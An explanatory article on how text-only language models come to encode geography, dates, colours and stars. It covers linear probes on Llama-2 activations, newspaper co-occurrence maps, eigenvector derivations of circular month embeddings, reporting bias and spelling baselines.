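# Spatial and physical knowledge that text-only language models acquire

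## What text-only models are and what it means for them to know about space

A text-only language model is a program trained solely to predict text, without images, sound or video at any stage. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text trillions of times, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. Although nobody sets them exercises in geography or physics, such models answer questions about where cities lie, which colours look alike and what happens to a dropped cup. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy study them to find out how much a learner can discover about the physical world from language alone.

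In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted a formula that estimates a place's latitude and longitude from the numbers a language model computes while processing its name. To locate Lagos, for example, a researcher feeds the word "Lagos" to the model, records those numbers and puts them through the formula. The study covered 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, and used Llama-2, a family of models that Meta trained on about two trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of text. With the largest Llama-2 model, the formula accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude among places that were not used to fit it. When plotted, the estimated locations form a recognisable map of the world. Llama-2 is old by the standards of 2026, but it is useful for studying what a model can learn about space from text alone, because its training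 included no pictures of maps.

### What counts as text

A text-only model is trained only on text, but that text can be about any subject. The text that developers collect from the web includes much besides prose. An encyclopedia article on Lima gives the city's position as roughly 12° south, 77° west, and tables of airports and weather stations list thousands of such coordinates. Web pages specify colours by codes, so "crimson" appears next to DC143C, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue light to mix. Some files contain drawings written as instructions, such as "draw a circle with this centre and radius". Photographs on the web often have captions written by sighted people. A model trained on all of this still counts as text-only.

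So a text-only model does have spatial data. Sighted people who have travelled and measured wrote most of the text it processes, and in places they recorded their measurements as numbers. The model receives no signal from a camera, a microphone or a body. The text also has gaps, since writers tend to leave out what everyone knows. When a text-only model gives the right latitude for Oslo, it may have used a coordinate table, thousands of passing remarks about Norway and snow, or both, and the answer alone does not show which.

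A harder case arises when one model writes training text for another. The practice is common. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek models in their training recipes. If the model that writes the text has processed photographs, some of what it learned from them may reach the second model in words. The second model is still text-only by the definition used here, because it received only text, but it is a poor choice for an experiment on what human writing alone can teach.

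### Which models qualify

Whether a model is text-only depends on how it was trained, and the kind of input it accepts is only a clue. Studies of GPT-4 show why this matters. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that accepts images as well as text, and did not disclose the details of its training data. Researchers then tested it with written questions about places, colours and objects, but its answers may draw on images from its training. If GPT-4 correctly describes the shape of a banana, the description may come from captions or from photographs, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which. Such studies are good evidence of what GPT-4 could do, but they are much weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text than studies of Llama-2 or of GPT-3, GPT-4's text-trained predecessor.

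In 2026 few leading models count as text-only, and the number is shrinking. The useful ones for research are open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can run and inspect them. Of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best documentation of being text-only. DeepSeek (2026) lists text as the sole modality of the V4 series in its model card, the data sheet that accompanies a release. The card describes the training data by source, such as the public internet and licensed collections, but does not expressly rule out images. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a card for a later version that NVIDIA hosts, explicitly gives the modality of the training data as text, with more than 32 trillion tokens used in pre-training (the long first phase of training, before developers tune a model for particular uses).

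GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably qualifies too. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3* lists text as the model's only input and traces it to the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Neither that page nor the model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, specifies the base model's training data. However, Z.ai's *Model Overview* describes a sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the first "native multimodal" model of the GLM-5 series, which roughly means that its training included images from the start. This indirectly suggests that GLM-5.3's training did not. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists text, images and video as that model's training data, so GLM-5.3-Flash is not a candidate for the studies discussed here.

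Most competitors have moved in the same direction as GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of mixed data, including images from the start of pre-training. It retired the older V4-Flash from its online service when the new model launched, though V4-Flash's published weights remain usable. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 also process images, and Hy4 is the first in its line to do so, according to the Vietnamese news report *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (CafeF, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen4-Max takes images and video, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* from the Korean outlet OhmyNews.

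A text-only model stops being text-only once it is trained further on pictures, because that training can alter the numbers it uses for words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, according to the description reproduced in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, builds on the architecture of V4-Flash, with added visual modules and continued training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* extends an earlier model, MiMo-V2-Flash, with encoders for vision and sound. Neither extended model counts as text-only, even if the model it started from had processed only text. The ancestry of later releases needs checking too. Brand and Lambert report that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the top-ranked open model of October 2026, reuses bases from the V2.5 generation, so we can't safely assume that it learned from text alone.

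### The tools

A *token* is the unit in which a model processes text, usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. "Lima" may be a single token, while "Ouagadougou" probably takes several. The model passes every token through a stack of *layers*, stages of computation that each revise the previous stage's result. The first layers represent "New York City" as little more than three separate words, and later layers can combine these into a representation of one place.

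An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In the largest Llama-2 model, the list has 8,192 entries. Activations depend on context, so "Lima" gets different numbers in "the mayor of Lima" and "Lima beans". But Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so each activation depends only on the text up to that token. At "New" in "New York City", nothing yet distinguishes New York from New Delhi. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore recorded the activation at the last token of each name.

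A *static word vector* is an older and simpler device, a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. Researchers compute it from the words that appear nearby. Suppose that in some collection of texts, "Oslo" appears near "fjord" 40 times and near "ceviche" twice, "Bergen" appears near "fjord" 35 times and near "ceviche" once, and "Lima" never appears near "fjord" but appears near "ceviche" 50 times. The pairs (40, 2), (35, 1) and (0, 50) already place Oslo close to Bergen and far from Lima. Real static vectors start from thousands of such counts per word, which are corrected for what chance would produce and compressed into a few hundred numbers. They are a useful baseline because if they yield as good a map as a large model does, the large model's extra machinery doesn't explain the map.

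The formula in the opening example is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the products to estimate a quantity such as latitude. To find the weights, Gurnee and Tegmark took a large set of places with known coordinates and minimised the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty on large weights. Even with the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could memorise the places it was fitted on, so the score that matters is the one on places not used for fitting.

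That score is usually *R²*, the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the mean)

R² compares a probe's squared errors with those from guessing the mean every time. Lagos lies at 6.5° north, Lima at 12.0° south and Oslo at 59.9° north, so their mean latitude is 18.1° north. Guessing that mean for all three gives squared errors that add up to about 2,788. If a probe puts Lagos at 10° north, Lima at 5° south and Oslo at 50° north, its squared errors add up to about 159, and R² is 1 − 159/2,788, or 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean on new places scores below 0. A probe with a high R² can still make large errors. This one puts Oslo about ten degrees too far south, which is more than a thousand kilometres.

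The remaining tool compares similarity structures and needs no fitting. *Similarity structure* is the pattern of which items in a set are close to which others, whatever space they lie in. On the globe, Lagos and Oslo are about 6,000 km apart, Lagos and Lima about 9,100, and Lima and Oslo about 11,000. If the distances between a model's activations for the same pairs of names are 2.1, 3.0 and 3.4 respectively, the rankings agree, even though the units aren't comparable. Three distances would match in rank by chance one time in six, so researchers use dozens or hundreds of items and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. The method works just as well for colours, where the second list can come from people's judgements of how alike two shades look.

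The two methods can disagree about the same model. A probe can recover latitude even when latitude accounts for little of the variation in the activations, whereas a comparison of distances reflects every difference between the names' activations. Gurnee and Tegmark observed that Llama-2's activations varied most along directions that separated kinds of place. The activations for two lakes on different continents may therefore be closer together than those for a lake and the town on its shore, which would lower the model's score in a distance comparison.

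### Three claims about knowing

People who disagree over whether a text-only model "knows where Oslo is" often mean different things. Some mean that the model gives correct answers about Oslo's location. Others mean that its internal states mirror the layout of the Earth, with Oslo in the right place. Still others mean that the word "Oslo" in the model's output refers to the actual city in Norway. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

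Correct answers are the easiest to test. Researchers ask for coordinates, pose puzzles about stacked or falling objects, or have the model write code that draws a picture, and compare the result with the truth. But a model could reproduce Oslo's coordinates from a table without internally representing Oslo as nearer to Lagos than to Lima. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, makes a more general version of this point in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023). She separates performance from competence and argues that neither successes nor failures reveal much about a model's competence until someone has worked out the processes behind them. She grants that this holds models to a higher standard than people, whose brains nobody can inspect so closely. In her view, the standard applies equally to claims that models understand and claims that they don't.

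A model's failures can also mislead us about what it knows. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman imagines someone who navigates Toronto with a good map but holds it the wrong way round relative to the compass. This person reliably gets lost, even though the map is still good. Similarly, a model might contain a usable layout of the world and still answer badly because the steps from the layout to the answer are faulty.

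Probes and similarity comparisons provide evidence about the claim of internal structure, though it helps to require more than resemblance. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature of the world or of the input, and he leaves open whether each is necessary. The state must carry information about the feature; the system must be able to exploit that information; exploiting it must enable the system to behave robustly with regard to the feature, even when circumstances change slightly; and the state must help cause that behaviour. He measures information as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and any amount above zero satisfies the first condition. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the streets even if its owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk, but in that case it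 meets only the first condition.

A probe with a high R² establishes only the first condition. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that being able to decode latitude with a probe does not imply that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation and checking whether the model's answers change as the supposed content predicts. Pavlick describes such an experiment outside geography, in which researchers edited a language model's internal record of Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. A geographical version would shift the activation for Lagos northwards and check whether the model's answers about the city's climate and neighbours change accordingly. Without such results, a sceptic can dismiss the decoded map as a by-product that the model does not use.

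Even a successful intervention would not show that a model's internal map refers to real places. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent features of the world or merely features of text. An internal map might represent how people write about places, and have the shape of the Earth because the writers live on it. One could look for cases where the text is wrong about the world, such as a village that every website puts in the wrong valley. A text-only model would presumably repeat the error, but so would a person who had only read about the village, and most of us would still say that this person was talking about a real place, though mistaken about its location. Comparisons with blind people, who also learn much about colour through language, and experiments that vary the training data can narrow the disagreement. The remaining disagreement is about what connects a word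 to the thing it stands for, which philosophers discuss as grounding.

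## What word statistics alone contain about places, times and colours

People tend to write about nearby places together. A report on a flood names several towns on the same river, and a bus timetable lists the villages along one road. Nearby places also share vocabulary. For example, "fjord" appears near both Oslo and Bergen, even when no text mentions both cities. The counts of which words appear near each other therefore vary with the distance between places, though the texts may never state where anything is. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, connect this to the geographer Waldo Tobler's 1970 principle that near things are more related than distant things, often called the first law of geography.

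### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to reconstruct a map of the United States from newspaper text, without any coordinates as input. They chose 50 large American cities and took a sample of three to five million words from each of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of city names and applied multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar items lie close together.

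The layouts correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*, where 1 is a perfect match. The best layout therefore explained about 28% of the variation (0.53 squared), far less than the 91% explained by the Llama-2 probe. But Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probe to thousands of known locations, while Louwerse and Zwaan used the true coordinates only to score the result.

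News stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have looked similar merely because "Tennessee" follows both. To test this, Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting how often two city names appeared within the same four or five words. The correlation was 0.32, which makes the newspaper format an unlikely explanation. The correlation is still modest, probably in part because some names are ambiguous. "New York" came out as similar to "new car" and "new house", and the method does not distinguish Washington the city from Washington the state, which is on the opposite side of the country.

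With better settings, Recchia and Louwerse obtained correlations above 0.6 for each of the same three newspapers. Leaving out very short documents produced the largest gains. They chose the settings by their results on the same 50 cities, so the correlations are somewhat optimistic. In a further experiment, they supplied the locations of 1,283 other American places. They estimated the location of each of the 50 cities by finding the places most strongly associated with it in web text, discarding those more than 600 miles from the most central one, and averaging the coordinates of the rest. The estimates correlated with the true locations at between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many associated places they used.

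Known locations also fix the map's orientation. A map made from word similarities alone could be rotated or mirrored and fit just as well. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged this, and Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, stress that such data give relative positions but do not distinguish north from south. A text-only language model has more information, since its training text includes coordinates and sentences about what lies north of what.

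Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students from Memphis to mark the 50 cities on a sheet showing only two crossing axes. The students' maps correlated with the real map at 0.56, which was not significantly better than the newspaper estimates, although the students did much better when latitude and longitude were scored separately. The students' estimates also correlated with the newspaper estimates, and Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that people may learn some geography by reading. That is possible, but the two sets of estimates would correlate even if the students had learned everything from maps, because both partly reflect where the cities really are.

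### From distance to waves

A correlation shows that the structure is there without explaining its shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape mathematically. Their starting point is a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] ÷ ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

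Here P(i, j) is the probability of the two words appearing near each other (within 16 words, with closer pairs counting for more), and P(i)P(j) is the probability expected by chance. The entry is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that do so three times as often, and −2 for words that never do. It closely approximates pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P(i, j) ÷ P(i)P(j). The correction for chance matters because, in Recchia and Louwerse's example, "horse" appears near "the" more often than near "saddle", but "saddle" is more informative.

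The next step turns the table into static word vectors. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec, a widely used algorithm for making such vectors, approximately learns the table's leading eigenvectors. An *eigenvector* is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. A word's vector consists of its entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. Working out the eigenvectors therefore lets us predict how the words will be arranged relative to each other.

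The theory's main assumption is that, within a family of words such as the months, the association between two words depends only on the distance between them. January should then be as strongly associated with February as June is with July. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the associations unchanged. They tested it on about 2.7 billion words of cleaned text from English Wikipedia. Months and years both came close to this symmetry, and their associations weakened roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

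A small example shows what follows. Suppose four towns lie on a ring road, and each has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.25 with the town opposite:

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **East** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **South** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **West** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives North 1, South −1 and the other two nothing. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and by the second row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The third and fourth rows give −0.75 and 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.75, so the pattern is an eigenvector. The full set is:

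| Pattern (North, East, South, West) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.25 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.75 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.75 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.25 |

The first pattern is the same for every town, so it doesn't distinguish them, and researchers remove it by subtracting the average. The two patterns with equal eigenvalues give the towns' main coordinates. Scaling each of these patterns to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of 0.75 puts North at (0.61, 0), East at (0, 0.61), South at (−0.61, 0) and West at (0, −0.61). The towns sit on a circle in the right order, although the table contained only strengths of association. The last pattern raises North and South by 0.25 and lowers East and West by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. The vectors for the months also have this shape.

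The two middle patterns are a cosine and a sine, sampled at four points around the ring. Waves appear because of the symmetry. If every town moves one place along the road, the table stays the same, so an eigenvector that moves along with the towns must still be an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Sines and cosines behave in just this way, since a shifted wave is always a mixture of the sine and the cosine of the same wavelength. For N evenly spaced places on a ring, the wave that completes n cycles has the eigenvalue

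λ(n) = sum over all distances d of C(d) cos(2πnd/N)

where C(d) is the association at distance d. In the example, one cycle gives 1 + 0 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.75, and two cycles give 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. Long waves have the larger eigenvalues when association fades smoothly with distance. Neighbours have similar values on a long wave, so their strong associations reinforce it, whereas on a short wave neighbours have opposite values and their contributions cancel.

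The months work in the same way with N = 12. Their two leading coordinates are cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which put month m on a circle in steps of 30 degrees. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports a median step of 31 degrees, measured on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so their longest wave completes about half a cycle between the first year and the last. The next-longest wave completes about one full cycle, and plotting the two against each other gives an open, horseshoe-like curve.

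Places vary in two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so their patterns can't be derived with exact formulas. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table in which association depended only on the distance between the states' centres, then computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, like long waves. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small text-only model from Google, though this match was judged by eye and is looser than the one for months. In Gemma, the strongest pattern separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The researchers excluded it because they attributed it to how the model splits text.

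The same theory explains why a linear probe can read off coordinates. Longitude rises steadily from one side of a map to the other. A wave that completes half a cycle across the map also rises, but flattens near the edges. Adding shorter waves in the right proportions straightens it, and a linear probe can do this because it computes a weighted sum of waves. For a probe that uses the r leading components, Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error that shrinks like 1/r for positions on a line, such as years, and like 1/√r for positions on a map, such as cities. Halving that limit takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for cities.

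Researchers fitted each probe to word vectors for 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on another 60. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years peaked when the number of components reached 60, enough for a probe to memorise its examples. Static vectors therefore already permit this kind of decoding, so researchers use them as a control for maps decoded from large models.

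### Why erasing the months' associations changes little

If the circle came only from how often months appear with each other, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this. Their abstract describes the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment itself they edited the table, setting the entry for every pair of months to the value for chance and leaving the rest alone. They then computed word vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the associations that the researchers had erased. (They left May out when finding the circle, for reasons given below.)

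The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that every seasonal word i has a peak date tᵢ, and that its frequency at date t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a bump centred on zero that averages out over the year. If words occur independently once the date is fixed, averaging over all dates gives

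P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peak dates. Translation symmetry, which the earlier argument had to assume, now follows from the fact that a hidden variable, the date, affects many words in the same way. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing the associations among twelve months changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words the leading waves hardly move.

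This result depends on compression. Vectors as long as the vocabulary could reproduce every entry of the table, including the erased ones. Shorter vectors keep only the strongest patterns, which many words share, and those patterns put December near "ski" and therefore near January.

Karkada and colleagues also built a table from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. The months came out in order, an effect that the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not have. They had picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, so the test shows that a few well-chosen words are enough, but not that such words would be easy to find without the months. The same should hold for geography, where rivers, dialect words, local dishes and football clubs all carry information about location. A model might then place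 two towns correctly even if no text in its training data mentioned both.

### Chords and stars

Months on a circle and places on a plane are special cases of a more general result. Later in 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any *symmetry group*, a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a ball. If these moves leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which patterns can appear in the word vectors, and their strengths depend on the text.

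The musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western harmony, in 371 chorales by Bach. Two kinds of move relate the chords: shifting them all up by the same interval, and flipping them in a way that swaps major and minor. A version of the table that averages the entries these moves would make equal accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the original. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music teaching. The predicted and measured positions of the chords agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

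For stars and constellations, the moves are rotations of the celestial sphere, and the counterparts of sines and cosines are functions called spherical harmonics. The three simplest give an object's position in the sky. Storan and colleagues found them in published activations of Mistral Large 2, a model that accepts only text, for 188 stars and constellations. To test whether text alone could supply the pattern, they measured co-occurrence in four old star guides totalling 131,000 words. It placed the objects on a sphere with an average similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, against 0.22 when they shuffled the positions. But they had chosen these four from 24 astronomy books because the co-occurrences in them already correlated with positions in the sky, which makes the match less surprising. The Wikipedia sample that yielded the circle of months was 130 times as large but had a correlation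 of only 0.01, because most of the relevant words have other meanings there, such as "Leo" as the name of a pope.

So the symmetry appears in particular kinds of text. A model trained on the whole web can process star guides along with other text, but a researcher who checks a general corpus may not find the pattern. Storan and colleagues also concede that many families of words will not have this symmetry.

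### What the statistics distort

Writers choose what is worth mentioning, so how often text mentions something is a poor guide to how often it happens. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name *reporting bias* to the possible gap between reality and its description in text. In a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Phrases such as "her head" or "my head" occurred about a thousand times as often as the same phrases with "gallbladder", although nearly everyone has both. The web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had more than a thousand motorcycle crashes for every plane crash in 2006.

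Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they observe that people try to say as much as is needed and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows. People also prefer to talk about what interests them. A writer will mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, if yellow is the usual colour. The correction for chance in the co-occurrence table compensates for the rarity of a word like "gallbladder", but it cannot restore pairings that writers leave out, such as "yellow" with "pencil". Only measurement can show how inaccurate this makes large models about the colours of objects.

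Some of the missing knowledge is present indirectly. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs. Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining such sentences for common sense. A table of word pairs loses most of this, because it records that "glass" and "break" occur together but omits the "but" and "didn't" that carry the implication. A language model that processes the whole sentence could in principle use it.

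Translation symmetry fails wherever writers treat one place or date as special. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve of years at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars. "May" is out of place among the word vectors of the months because it is also a verb. Gemma 2 2B can correct this when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, which no static vector can do.

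Capitals and famous places should cause larger errors, although Karkada and colleagues did not test them. Fame alone does not cause these errors, because the formula divides out how often each name occurs. In Louwerse and Zwaan's sample of the *Los Angeles Times*, "Washington" appeared 2,404 times and "Los Angeles" only 948, though Los Angeles had nearly six times the population. The errors come from which names appear together. "Washington" often stands for the American government, so it appears with "Moscow" and "Beijing" far more than distance would predict. "Venice" appears in texts about Stockholm and Amsterdam because people call each of them the Venice of the North. A map built from these associations would probably place capitals too close to one another and too far from the small towns around them. Newspapers may also distort the positions of nearby places. Louwerse and Zwaan found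 larger errors for western cities in the *Los Angeles Times* than in the two New York papers, and smaller errors for cities further east.

Colour words are a harder case for the theory. Karkada and colleagues list the colour wheel among the concepts that form a circle, like the months, and cite earlier studies that found hues arranged in a circle inside language models, but they did not measure how often colour words occur together. Exceptions seem likely because some contrasting colours are often mentioned together. Red and green are roughly opposite on the colour wheel, yet they frequently appear together in texts about traffic lights and Christmas. Black and white differ as much in lightness as two colours can, but are among the colour words most often put side by side in English.

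## Reading maps and timelines out of a model's activations

Co-occurrence counts alone give a rough map of American cities. A large model's activations could contain a better one, since the model learns from whole sentences and from the coordinates in some texts. But an activation also reflects everything else the model associates with a name. To isolate location and date, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to the activations of two families of text-only models: Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Pythia, with 160 million to 6.9 billion.

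The study used six datasets, three of places and three of dated people, works and headlines. The world set consists of cities, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and leaves out places whose English article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The American set adds counties, postcodes and colleges, and the New York set comes from the city government's list of places such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The other three sets contain historical figures since 1000 BC with their year of death, songs, films and books since 1950 with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 with their publication dates.

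### The probe and its scores

For each layer, the activations form a table A, with one row per name and one column for each number in the activation. A second table, Y, holds the true coordinates or dates. The probe's weights W are those that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty on large weights. This method, ridge regression, has an exact solution:

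W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. With one column, the formula reduces to Σay ÷ (Σa² + λ). Suppose three places have activations of −1, 0 and 1, and their latitudes are 20 degrees south of the average, at the average, and 20 degrees north of it. Without a penalty, the weight is 40/2 = 20, and the probe predicts all three latitudes exactly. With λ = 2, the weight is 40/4 = 10, and the probe puts the outer places too close to the middle. But the penalty also makes the probe depend less on quirks of the names it was fitted on, which matters when there are thousands of columns. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one training example at a time and checking the error on it.

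The table gives R² on unseen names, for activations taken 60 per cent of the way through each model.

| Set | Names | Llama-2 7B, linear | Llama-2 70B, linear | Llama-2 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
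| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 trained on about two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, though the two families differ in other ways.

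The nonlinear probes were small neural networks with 256 units, which can fit curved relationships that a weighted sum cannot. They improved R² by at most 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so location and date seem to be available in linear form. The wave patterns that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics would explain why.

Other quantities are harder to recover with a linear probe. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, a 2025 study of models trained on such descriptions, including the small Llama-3.2-1B, found that a linear probe could recover coordinates but a nonlinear probe was more accurate. When a linear probe estimated the distance between two places from their combined activations, R² was only 0.20. This low score doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent location poorly, because even a probe given perfect coordinates for both places would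 need to square and add the differences, which a linear probe cannot do.

Scores were about the same whether the prompt gave only a place's name, asked for its latitude and longitude, or added a hint that it was in New York. This makes sense because a model that processes text from left to right needs activations at the name that are useful for whatever might follow, including a question about location. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in all capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, probing worked best at a full stop added to the end, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole sentence there.

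### What the spelling gives away

Some names indicate a place's location even before a model processes them. About a quarter of the entries in the world set included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reworded this as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the state's name. Letter sequences such as "shire" and "ovsk" are much more common in some countries than in others.

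Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well spelling alone predicts location and date. He used counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, with the same training and test names as the original study. The predictions had an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for American places and 0.33 for New York. For the dated sets, the R² was 0.60 for historical figures and 0.45 for headlines, but only 0.16 for songs, films and books.

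To see what the model adds, Garg calculates how much of the remaining variation the probe accounts for:

(R² of the probe − R² of spelling) ÷ (1 − R² of spelling)

For world places, the share of what spelling leaves unexplained that can be read from the largest Llama-2 model's activations is (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ 0.39, or about 0.77. For American places it is 0.75. Spelling therefore inflates the headline figures but does not fully account for them. For New York, however, the largest model's score of 0.36 falls within the margin of error for spelling (0.29 to 0.37), and the smallest model's 0.22 falls below it. Names in this set often contain a borough or a number, which could account for everything the probe found.

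Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively best on New York, and suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models may just make better use of borough names.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies another city, Los Angeles, by comparing models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemma families before and after further training on descriptions tied to locations. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, is text-only. Nonlinear probes recovered coordinates more accurately after the extra training. Because that training supplied location directly, we can infer little from the improvement about what models learn from ordinary text, except that their maps could still become more accurate. When the training gave GPT-OSS locations as text, the model's activations did not sort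 into coherent areas of the city, whereas two other ways of encoding location produced continuous regions.

### A map or a list of countries

A probe can reach a high R² even if the model contains no map. Suppose the activations encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude and longitude, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The resulting plot would look like a world map, but its layout would come from the coordinates used to fit the probe.

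Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out a whole country when fitting the probe and then using the probe to locate places in that country. They scored the results by *proximity error*, the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted location is. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a random one 0.5. A 500 km error is serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States but minor in Siberia, and this measure accounts for the difference.

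| Set (block left out) | Llama-2 70B, normal | Llama-2 70B, block left out |
|---|---|---|
| World (country) | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US (state) | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City (borough) | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (century) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (decade) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines (year) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a place's country was left out of the probe's training data, about 16 per cent of the other places had predicted locations nearer to its true location than its own predicted location was, up from 7 per cent. This was still far below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

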